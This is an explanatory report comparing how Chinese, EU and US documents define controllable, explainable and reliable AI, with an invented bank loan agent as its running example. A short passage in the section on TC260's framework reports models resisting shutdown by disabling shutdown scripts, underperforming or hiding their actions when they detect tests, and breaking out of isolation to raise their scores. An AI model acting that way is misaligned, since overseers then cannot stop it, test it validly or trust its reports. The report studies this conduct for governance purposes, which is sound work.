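# Controllability, transparency and external assessment as requirements for trustworthy AI

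## What does it mean to require that an AI system be trustworthy?

Trustworthy AI is a common name for a set of requirements. People should be able to control and stop an AI system, find out what it is for and why it produced a particular output, and rely on it to work consistently, even when conditions change or someone attacks it. A committee of Chinese government advisers put these requirements into one paragraph in 2019, and later Chinese, European and American documents have their own lists. Governments increasingly want someone other than the developer to check that systems meet the requirements.

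An AI model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Most people encounter a model only as part of an AI system, which is the model together with the software, tools, data, safeguards and people through which somebody uses it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little human direction between steps.

An imaginary bank rents a general-purpose model from a technology company and builds a loan agent around it. The agent reads each loan application, looks up the applicant's accounts and credit history, and scores the application. It writes to customers to request missing documents or tell them the outcome, and it can raise or lower an existing customer's credit limit. The system around the model includes the bank's records, a mail program, a connection to the ledger of credit limits, a cap on how far the agent may change a limit, and a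 few loan officers who watch a queue of its actions.

A test of the model alone would miss most of that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, warns of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, the rented model might answer every question about lending rules correctly while the ordinary software that caps credit limits has a bug.

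The technology company is the developer, and the bank is the deployer because it puts the system to use. The loan applicant is an affected person, who is subject to the outcome but did not choose the system and cannot inspect it. The line between developer and deployer is not always clear. Brundage and colleagues also count a company as a developer if it significantly extends what an existing model can do, for instance by giving it tools. They are writing about firms at the frontier of the technology, which a bank is not, but a bank that connects a rented model to its credit ledger has arguably done some development. The distinction matters if the agent fails and each firm blames the other.

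### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins with this distinction. A customer can trust a loan agent that makes terrible decisions, or distrust one that makes good ones. The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which is rational (for example, because good evidence supports it), from well-grounded trust, whose target really is trustworthy. Tests and inspections can only provide justification, because a system can be untrustworthy even when the evidence for trusting it is good.

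Trust and trustworthiness both depend on the task. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review across several disciplines, finds that philosophers and psychologists agree that one may trust somebody with one job and not with another. So it makes little sense to ask whether an AI loan agent is trustworthy without specifying the task. Scoring a salaried applicant with a long credit history is a different job from cutting credit limits at three in the morning when nobody is staffing the queue.

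Calling software trustworthy raises a philosophical difficulty. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something extra. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but are disappointed rather than betrayed when one breaks. A trustworthy person must be both competent and willing, and on some accounts willing out of goodwill or moral commitment. It is doubtful that an AI loan agent has anything like this willingness, and a bank examiner would not know how to look for it.

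Trustworthiness can be defined without reference to motives. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines it as a system's capability to fulfil explicit commitments set in advance, which it calls contracts. There is typically one contract for each capability, such as predictive performance or fairness, and an assessor can compare each contract with the evidence. But the system's designers typically write the contracts, and a bank that chooses its own promises can keep all of them by promising very little. This is one reason for governments to set requirements of their own.

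Researchers also disagree about what evidence should count. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, reports a tension between people who base trustworthiness on being able to see how a system works and people who base it on demonstrated reliability, even if the system is opaque. The second view has obvious appeal for the bank, which may see no reason to examine how the agent works if it has made fifty thousand sound decisions.

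*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes a system's behavioural properties, which an observer can define from inputs and outputs alone, from the cognitive properties that AI systems also have, which depend on how they reach their decisions. If the loan agent refuses mostly the right people but does so because of their postcodes, its record will look fine until the bank opens a branch in another town. A record also covers only situations that have already come up, so there is none for a stop button that nobody has ever pressed.

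### The Chinese principle of 2019

On 17 June 2019, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) published eight principles for what it called responsible AI. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), China's Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that March, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chair and members from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two technology companies.

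The fifth principle in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has the heading "Secure/safe and controllable". It says that AI systems should keep becoming more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. They should also "gradually achieve" four more qualities, which are being auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. The principle also includes robustness, tamper-resistance and a capability to assess and manage the safety of AI.

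The first four words name properties that engineers can build into a system. The next four describe whether other people can audit it, supervise it, trace its actions and rely on it. The committee seems to have thought that trustworthiness comes late, once the engineering is good enough and outsiders can check it. Safety assessment differs from both groups because it requires people and institutions able to carry it out. The verbs are noncommittal throughout. "Gradually achieve" sets no level or date, so nobody could breach it. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes all eight principles as "aspirational".

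Translation affects what the principle appears to require. DigiChina's "tamper-resistance" translates 抗干扰性, which literally means resistance to interference. The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an English version published by China Daily that also translates the committee's name differently, uses "anti-interference performance". Tampering is done by a person, but interference can be accidental, such as a smudge on a scanned payslip. An assessor using DigiChina's translation would test the loan agent with forgeries, while one using the China Daily version would test it with bad scans, and both could claim to be following the principle.

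The heading contains a larger ambiguity because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, while security concerns deliberate abuse or sabotage. Even specialists translate the word differently. When China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) issued a document on generative AI in 2024, it used "security" in its English title, but an American translation team used "safety".

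The phrase "secure and controllable" entered Chinese rules for bank computer systems in 2014, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). The rules used it to require, among other things, that certain software and hardware be under Chinese intellectual property rights and have a controllable supply chain. Sheehan thinks that senior leaders who called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" were long referring more to national security and sovereign control than to the technical safety of the systems. Ethical norms from 2021 made human control explicit, and it remains among the principles in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026).

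Controllability appears next to explainability and robustness in the fifth principle, which suggests a technical reading. A system is controllable in this sense if a human or another outside agent can observe it, intervene in it, take over from it and stop it. Using only domestic parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loan agent to be controllable in this way.

### From a principle to a finding

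Experts told China Daily that the principles would give scientists and lawmakers a framework (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). Several steps separate a framework from knowledge about any one system. A legislature or regulator turns the principle into a binding legal duty. A standards body turns the duty into a technical standard, with procedures and thresholds. A tester then applies the standard to a system and reports a finding.

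For the invented bank, the steps might go like this:

- **Principle:** AI should be controllable.
- **Legal duty:** A bank must make sure that its staff can stop automated credit decisions.
- **Technical standard:** A stop command must take effect within 60 seconds.
- **Test:** An assessor presses stop twenty times on a Tuesday morning.
- **Finding:** The agent stopped in time in all twenty trials.

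Every step is reasonable, but the finding does not establish whether anyone can stop the agent at night or what happens to the letters already waiting in the mail program.

Chinese rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, show how the later steps work in practice. A set of Interim Measures creates the legal duty, and TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is the standard that supports them. A company that registers a service with the authorities has to assess it against that standard and submit a report. The standard lists 31 safety risks, and its main measure is the "sampling qualified rate", the percentage of samples that contain none of them. If an assessor draws 1,000 outputs and finds at least one listed risk in 30 of them, the rate is 97%. Later standards, described in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI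 Safety* (2025), require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly.

A principle can apply more narrowly when it becomes a duty. The 2019 committee wrote about AI systems in general, but TC260's standard applies to services that generate content for the public. The standard might cover the loan agent's letters to customers, but it probably would not cover the agent's scores or its changes to credit limits, which can hurt people most.

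The meaning of a word can also change when it is written into a standard. Under "reliability", TC260 tells providers to improve the format of generated content and raise the share of it that is valid, so that it is more helpful to users. This has little to do with consistent performance over time. The meaning of "safety" changes even more. Some of the listed risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, would be recognised anywhere, but China Media Project points out that violations of "core socialist values" come first. Its researcher asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that one set of sample test questions treats as a threat to national unity. Two named no programme. This was a tiny trial by a critical observer, but it shows how an answer can pass a safety test without helping the person who asked. Any committee that measures "safe"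 or "reliable" has to choose what to count, and the sampling qualified rate counts a leaked address and a politically awkward sentence in the same way.

Tests also miss things because they only sample a system's behavior. Two thousand questions are a small part of what customers might ask, and a company that knows the questions can prepare for them. Sometimes the standard sets no threshold for the tester to apply. For financial information services, for example, TC260 calls for protective measures appropriate to the level of risk, so someone has to decide what is appropriate.

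Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models, engineers change the surrounding software and people find new uses for it. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. Companies may also ignore the standard. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far Chinese AI companies will heed these standards in their rush to develop new models.

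### First, second and third parties

It also matters who does the testing. The usual vocabulary comes from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, which excludes unstated expectations even if everyone shares them.

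The bank carries out first-party assessment when it tests its own loan agent or hires a consultant to do so on its behalf and under its control. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in what is being assessed, such as the bank when it examines the model it rents. ISO/IEC also includes consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law in this category. Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest, such as a testing laboratory that neither the bank nor the technology company controls.

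External assessment is a looser term for examination by a body other than the developer or user. For the loan agent, both the laboratory and the regulator qualify, but the bank's consultant does not, even one from a separate firm.

### Six claims about the loan agent

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. "Our AI is trustworthy" is too vague to confirm. The hypothetical bank could instead make one specific claim under each requirement. The figures in these claims are also invented.

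| Requirement | Meaning | The bank's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | A human or another outside agent can observe the system, intervene in it, take over from it and stop it | A loan officer can watch every action in the queue, stop the agent within 60 seconds at any hour, and finish the open cases by hand. No letter leaves and no limit changes until a person restarts the agent. |
| Transparency | Information about the system's purpose, construction, limits and use is available to those who need it | Before applying, every applicant learns that an AI system will score the application, what kinds of data it uses, what it is known to do badly and where to object. |
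| Explainability | The reasons for an output can be given in a form that their audience understands | Every refusal letter states the main reasons in plain language, and those reasons are the ones that in fact lowered the score. |
| Reliability | Consistent performance as intended, under stated conditions and over a stated time | Over any three months, on ordinary applications from the bank's home region, the agent's decisions match the written credit policy in at least 98 cases out of 100. |
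| Robustness | Performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those expected | The match stays at 95 out of 100 or better when applications contain spelling mistakes, bad scans or gaps, and when unemployment rises sharply. |
| Security | Resistance to people who try to misuse, manipulate, steal or disable the system | Nothing that an applicant writes or uploads can make the agent raise a credit limit or reveal another customer's data. |

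These claims need different kinds of evidence. A large enough sample of past decisions can support the reliability claim to within a known margin. Even a thousand failed attacks would not prove the security claim, because it is a universal negative and a single successful attack would refute it. The explainability claim requires the letter to be not only clear but also faithful, meaning that the reasons it states really did lower the score.

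Some of the claims can also be true of an agent when others are false. An agent may match the credit policy in 99 cases out of 100 but have no working stop control, or it may be easy to fool even though anyone can stop it. The applicant can check for herself whether she received the notice and whether she understands the letter. For nearly everything else, she depends on what the bank, the developer or an outside assessor tells her.

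## How do national documents define controllable, explainable and reliable AI?

A bank that has to show its government that a loan agent is controllable, explainable and reliable needs to know how the government defines those words. China's fullest definitions are in a set of rules for ethics committees and a safety framework that a standards committee has rewritten every September since 2024. The European Union's definitions are in a law on AI systems. In the United States, a federal agency publishes definitions that companies don't have to use.

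### Ethics review in China

On 3 April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains an unofficial English translation. The measures cover work that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, or life and health, among other things. Anyone doing such work must submit it to an ethics committee. Article 15 lists six matters for the committee to focus on, two of which come close to being definitions.

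Under "controllability and trustworthiness", the committee has to consider:

- whether models and systems are robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in their basic operation
- whether the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

Engineers usually treat robustness as a separate property from controllability. Combining them makes some sense, because an agent that behaves erratically whenever it receives a bad scan is out of control in the everyday sense, no matter how many controls the bank has installed. But robustness does not help a person stop the agent. If a loan officer mistypes an instruction, a very robust agent will reliably carry out the mistake.

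The item about users comes closer to the engineering sense, but Article 15 does not define who counts as a user or what "basic operation" includes. The committee might accept an arrangement in which a loan officer can pause the agent but cannot take over its open cases. The article also does not explicitly mention stopping the system, although a sensible emergency plan would presumably cover that.

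Under "transparency and explainability", the committee considers whether the developers reasonably disclose the purpose, operating logic, ways of interaction and potential risks of their algorithms, models and systems. It also considers whether they use effective technical means to make the system more explainable. Most of this is transparency, because it concerns information about the system in general. The bank could meet the disclosure part with a clear web page about its agent, and the explainability part with a tool that generates reasons for each score. Article 15 does not require those reasons to be faithful, and it gives a refused applicant no right to see them.

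Reliability has no heading of its own among the six matters, so a committee could review all six without asking how often the agent gets an ordinary application right. The commentary in Geopolitechs summarises the controllability item as whether a system is "controllable and reliable", but the translation of the article itself uses "trustworthiness". The two words are easy to swap, but showing that a system is reliable takes different evidence from showing that it is trustworthy.

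The measures also cover traceability separately, meaning whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms, models and systems at each stage. Traceability matters for control too, because a loan officer who wants to undo an AI agent's last forty changes has to know what they were.

It is a little unclear how binding the measures are. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, uses the word "guideline", but the articles repeatedly use "shall", and a committee can reject a project or suspend one it has already approved. Geopolitechs compares the procedure to administrative approval. Most of the checking is internal, because the committee normally belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews, though outside experts re-examine activities on a special list. It is arguable whether the measures cover the bank's agent. Building it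 is technological development, and refusing people credit may well raise ethical risks, but Article 2, which sets the scope, mentions neither banks nor lending.

The draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* lists respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability among its principles. In the final Article 3, the agencies replaced these with privacy and security but kept controllability and trustworthiness.

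### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260, the standards committee behind the generative AI standard, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The idea of losing control of AI became more concrete over the framework's three editions.

The 2024 edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework described loss of human control over AI as a possibility for the distant future. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

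The 2025 edition also gained an appendix called "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that loss of control comes first in the appendix. The appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Elsewhere in the edition, TC260 recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He was writing on the regulator's own website, so a favorable assessment was to be expected.

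By September 2026, TC260 could draw on industry reports of unintended autonomous behaviour, which its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) summarises in a box. According to the reports, some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolation and into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour creates new difficulties for operational controllability, interruptibility and the validity of safety tests.

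Naming interruptibility separately is useful because a loan officer may be able to correct the agent's scores and reword its letters in every ordinary case, and still find that the stop command does nothing. A committee applying Article 15 of the ethics measures could miss this difference between steering an agent and stopping it.

TC260 describes explainability and robustness mostly by the problems that arise without them. Deep learning has complex logic and opaque reasoning, so people have trouble predicting an output or tracing it to a cause, which makes it hard to fix errors and hold someone responsible for them. These are an engineer's or investigator's reasons for wanting explanations, and they differ from those of a credit applicant who wants to know whether to pay off her credit card before reapplying.

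According to TC260, robustness can fail because the operating environment is complicated and changeable, or because someone maliciously interferes with the system. This covers both smudged and forged payslips. TC260 also observes that judgments based on statistics cannot be absolutely reliable, and uses this to help explain why models make things up. The warning is fair, but it doesn't help the bank decide how many errors would be too many.

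Appendix 3 of the 2026 edition has the same title as the earlier appendix on trustworthy AI. It takes up two pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for the appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), an analysis in a Korean online newspaper, the principles in Appendix 3 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. An engineer could not build either principle into an AI system such as a loan agent, so trustworthiness here partly describes how countries should behave towards one another.

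The framework is not law. In an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. A Chinese bank that ignored it would break no rule but might have a difficult inspection. Parts of it may also become binding. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it only four months after the first edition, and that some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States will do the same with its own voluntary guidance.

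Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system of checks that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. His account appears in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio broadcaster. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology support centre, says that compliance testing still has gaps and that regular professional tests are urgently needed for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Both men's institutions helped to write the framework, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which makes Wang's admission somewhat more credible.

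### Chinese rules for agents

In May 2026, between the second and third editions, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a version of the Reuters report that The Straits Times also carried, summarises the duties. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final decision.

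This is the most practical of the Chinese descriptions of control. Discovering, intervening and blocking correspond roughly to observing a system, intervening in it and stopping it. Recovery goes further and covers repairing the damage. If the loan agent wrongly cuts two hundred credit limits overnight, stopping it prevents more cuts, but someone still has to restore the limits and write to the customers whose cards were declined.

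"Final decision" is less clear. It could mean that an officer approves each limit change in advance, or that an officer may reverse a change afterwards. Allowing only later reversal would cost the bank much less, but it would be much worse for a customer trying to pay at a till.

According to OhmyNews, Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 settles part of this by requiring that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. A human must approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it must revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. The bank would still have to decide which operations are high-risk, which would probably include raising a limit by 20,000 euros but probably not by 200.

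China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind. It could turn "intervene" and "block" into tests that a company has to pass. Until it exists, a bank has a fairly good description of control, but one that is hard to enforce.

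### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, so the loan agent would count as high-risk if the bank operated in Europe. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists robustness, detailed documentation, traceability and human oversight among these requirements. The relevant wording is in Articles 13 to 15 of the Act.

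The EU AI Act uses the term "human oversight" where Chinese texts use "controllability". Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

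Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. After approving nine hundred sensible limit changes, a loan officer may approve an unreasonable one despite having every technical means to stop it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions that cover, among other things, their accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The Act does not define "explainable", but Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than the Chinese ethics measures because it concerns an individual person's case.

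Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. Consistency over time is close to what engineers call reliability, though the article does not use that word. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the AI system. The article covers deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause mistakes, in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. An assessor in Europe would therefore record a smudged payslip under robustness and a forged one under cybersecurity, while TC260 puts both under one heading.

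The Act has the strongest legal force of all these texts, but the duties in Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the provider of a credit-scoring system will check its own compliance before the system goes into service, and public authorities can investigate afterwards. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank, which built an agent around a rented model, would probably be both provider and deployer, and would then both write and receive the instructions that Article 13 requires.

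### NIST's framework in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

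NIST's definition of reliability, taken from an international standard, is the most careful in these documents. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST pairs reliability with validity, which requires evidence that the system does what its intended use demands. Reliability alone is not enough because a loan agent could consistently apply an outdated credit policy.

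According to NIST, a robust system should both maintain its performance and limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. An agent that passes a case to a loan officer when it encounters an unfamiliar kind of payslip would do well by this definition, although it would score badly on a test that counted only correct decisions.

NIST also separates three ideas that other documents run together. Transparency answers the question of what happened in the system, explainability the question of how it reached a decision, and interpretability the question of why, including what the output means to the person reading it. Suppose the agent refuses a freelance translator:

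- **Transparency:** The bank can show that an AI system scored her application on 3 March, using her account history and two tax returns.
- **Explainability:** An engineer can show that the variation in her monthly income lowered the score more than any other factor.
- **Interpretability:** The translator learns that the bank considers her income too irregular for a loan of this size, and that a smaller loan might be possible.

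A document that requires only "explainability" lets a company choose whichever explanation is easier to produce. The company could provide an engineer's account that may be correct but useless to the person affected by the score, or a friendly sentence in a letter that may be clear but unrelated to the score.

NIST does not list controllability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. Its section on safety mentions the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system as one of several practical approaches. A company could therefore address every characteristic on the list without testing whether it can shut its system down.

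NIST's framework is voluntary, and no one checks whether a company follows it unless the company or a customer arranges a check. NIST expects organisations to balance the characteristics against one another according to how they use the system. A bank could therefore accept a less explainable model because it is more accurate, provided it has considered the trade-off. NIST is now revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

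### Definitions from elsewhere

Many governments have adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, although the principles are not legally binding. Under a provision added in 2024, people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD also wants people adversely affected by an AI system to be able to challenge its output, not just receive information about it.

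The British government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* defines transparency as the communication of appropriate information about an AI system to relevant people. It defines explainability as the extent to which relevant parties can access, interpret and understand how the system makes decisions. Existing regulators apply these principles in their own fields, and the white paper created no new legal duty. Both definitions depend heavily on who counts as "relevant". If a bank uses AI to assess applications, for example, a regulator could read the word to include the applicant or only the bank.

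Singapore's AI Verify testing framework has separate headings for transparency, explainability, safety, security and robustness. It also has one for repeatability and reproducibility. This is narrower than reliability, because an agent that wrongly rejects the same qualified applicant every time is still repeatable.

### Controllable by whom?

The documents differ on who should be able to control an AI system. In the Chinese ethics measures and the policy on agents, it is the user. In Article 14 of the AI Act, it is a person the deployer has assigned to the job. TC260's Framework 3.0 includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi Jinping used almost the same words at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but this wording does not specify which humans should have control.

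The bank's loan officers can stop the agent, but the technology company can change the rented model overnight or withdraw it altogether. In Framework 3.0, TC260 makes a similar complaint about closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Their makers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders have difficulty auditing and users cannot adjust. By contrast, anyone can download an open model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the maker cannot repair every copy.

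The older Chinese meaning of "secure and controllable", from the 2014 rules for bank computers, concerned the country's dependence on foreign technology. A bank that runs on foreign chips and software can lose access to updates or spare parts because of another government's decision. Its staff may still be able to stop the system but unable to keep it running. Controllability in this older sense includes the ability to keep a system running, which the engineering definition leaves out.

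Framework 3.0 still reflects that worry. TC260 lists among AI's inherent risks that certain countries may use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. It puts this risk under supply-chain security and uses "operational controllability" for models that resist shutdown, so the two meanings of controllability now have separate entries. In the preface, however, TC260 still commits to ensuring that AI is "secure and controllable" (安全可控) and does not indicate which meaning it intends.

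Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but frame and rank them differently. TC260's box on models that disable their shutdown scripts, for example, describes a risk that an American laboratory might describe in the same way. OhmyNews therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that the United States fears technology escaping from humans, while China fears it escaping from the order of state and society. Still, Sheehan and Singer write of the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If control by officials counts as human control, a system could be under human control even though the people it affects have no say in it.

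None of these texts gives the loan applicant control over the agent. At most, she can get an explanation or challenge the outcome after the bank has acted.

### The documents compared

| Document | What it asks for | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures (China, April 2026) | **Controllable:** robust in open and extreme conditions; users can control, guide and intervene; monitoring and emergency plans. **Explainable:** disclosure of purpose, logic and risks; technical means. **Reliable:** no separate definition. | Trial measures of ten government agencies, with mandatory wording | The organisation's own ethics committee or a service centre; outside experts for listed activities |
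| Policy on agents (China, May 2026) | **Controllable:** developers can discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision. | Government policy; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Developers, with security assessments and outside testing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (China, September 2026) | **Controllable:** always under human control; people can interrupt it. **Explainable:** people can predict outputs, trace them and correct errors. **Robust:** withstands changing conditions and malicious interference. | Guidance | Companies themselves, third parties and regulators |
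| AI Act, Articles 13–15 (European Union, 2024) | **Human oversight:** people can understand, override and stop the system. **Transparent:** deployers can interpret the output. **Robust:** resilient to errors and faults, with consistent performance. | Binding law; applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | For credit scoring, the provider, then public authorities |
| AI Risk Management Framework (United States, 2023) | **Controllable:** not a separate characteristic; shutdown and intervention come under safety. **Explainable:** how the system decided, with "what" and "why" kept separate. **Reliable:** performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. | Voluntary; under revision | Whoever the organisation chooses |

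### Where the texts agree and differ

Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds an emerging consensus among organisations and jurisdictions on transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. The Chinese texts largely use the same terms. Governments that disagree on much else want people to be able to intervene in AI systems, developers to disclose what the systems are for, and the systems to keep working when conditions are not ideal.

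The documents agree less once an assessor has to reach a verdict. If a loan agent has an excellent stop button but fails on bad scans, a Chinese ethics committee could fault its controllability. Under the EU AI Act, the same agent could satisfy Article 14 on oversight and fail Article 15 on robustness. If a bank describes an agent's general workings well but the agent gives refused applicants no reasons, it might pass the Chinese review of explainability, while in Europe an applicant could demand an explanation under Article 86.

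The documents also differ on who an explanation is for: someone who must trace and repair a fault (TC260), the deployer (Article 13 of the AI Act), or the person looking at the output (NIST's "why"). If a bank wrote one explanation for all three, it would probably satisfy only the engineer tracing the fault.

China's measures, the three European articles and NIST's definitions also contain no figures, such as how quickly a system must stop or what share of its decisions must be right. The loan agent's 60 seconds and 98 cases out of 100 would therefore be the bank's own choice until a regulator or standards body set other numbers.

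## What makes an AI system controllable?

Engineers used the term "controllable" long before governments applied it to AI. It has an exact meaning in control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats. That meaning shows how a control can work perfectly and still be unable to steer part of a system.

### The rank condition

A control theorist describes a system by a list of n numbers, called its state and written x. An operator influences the state through an input, u. In the simplest case, the state changes according to a linear rule:

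x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes which parts of the state the input acts on. The system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

To check whether every state is reachable, an engineer forms a matrix whose columns are B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. B is the direction in which the input pushes the state. AB is the direction in which the system's own motion then carries that push, and the later columns follow the push further. All states are reachable exactly when the matrix has rank n, meaning its columns span n independent directions.

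Take a system with two state variables, where A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Written out, the rule is:

- x₁′ = x₁ + u
- x₂′ = 2x₂

AB is (1, 0), the same as B, so the matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. The operator can move x₁ anywhere but has no influence on x₂. If x₂ starts at 1, it will pass 400 after three units of time.

The loan agent could have a similar fault if its pause command blocked changes to credit limits but didn't stop the mail program. An assessor who tested the command by watching only the credit limits would see it work every time, even though letters were still going out.

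Controllability depends on where the influence of each input ends up, so making a system controllable does not necessarily require more inputs. If B is (1, 1) instead, then AB is (1, 2), the rank is 2, and a single input can steer both variables because they respond at different speeds.

The rank condition also assumes that the input can be as large as the operator likes. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the operator can still bring x₁ back from 0.9, but once x₁ has passed 1, no permitted input can stop it growing. So a control may act on the right variable and still fail if the operator uses it too late.

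### Where the analogy with AI fails

Nobody can write down the matrices A and B for a language model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenCtrl* that generative models are nonlinear and high-dimensional, with unknown dynamics, and therefore estimate controllability by sampling. They start a conversation with a model, try many inputs, and measure some feature of the outputs, such as their length. The values they can reach from nearly all starting points form the model's controllable set.

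The number of samples they need follows from a short argument. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in m tries is (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one is no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, the number of tries has to satisfy:

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

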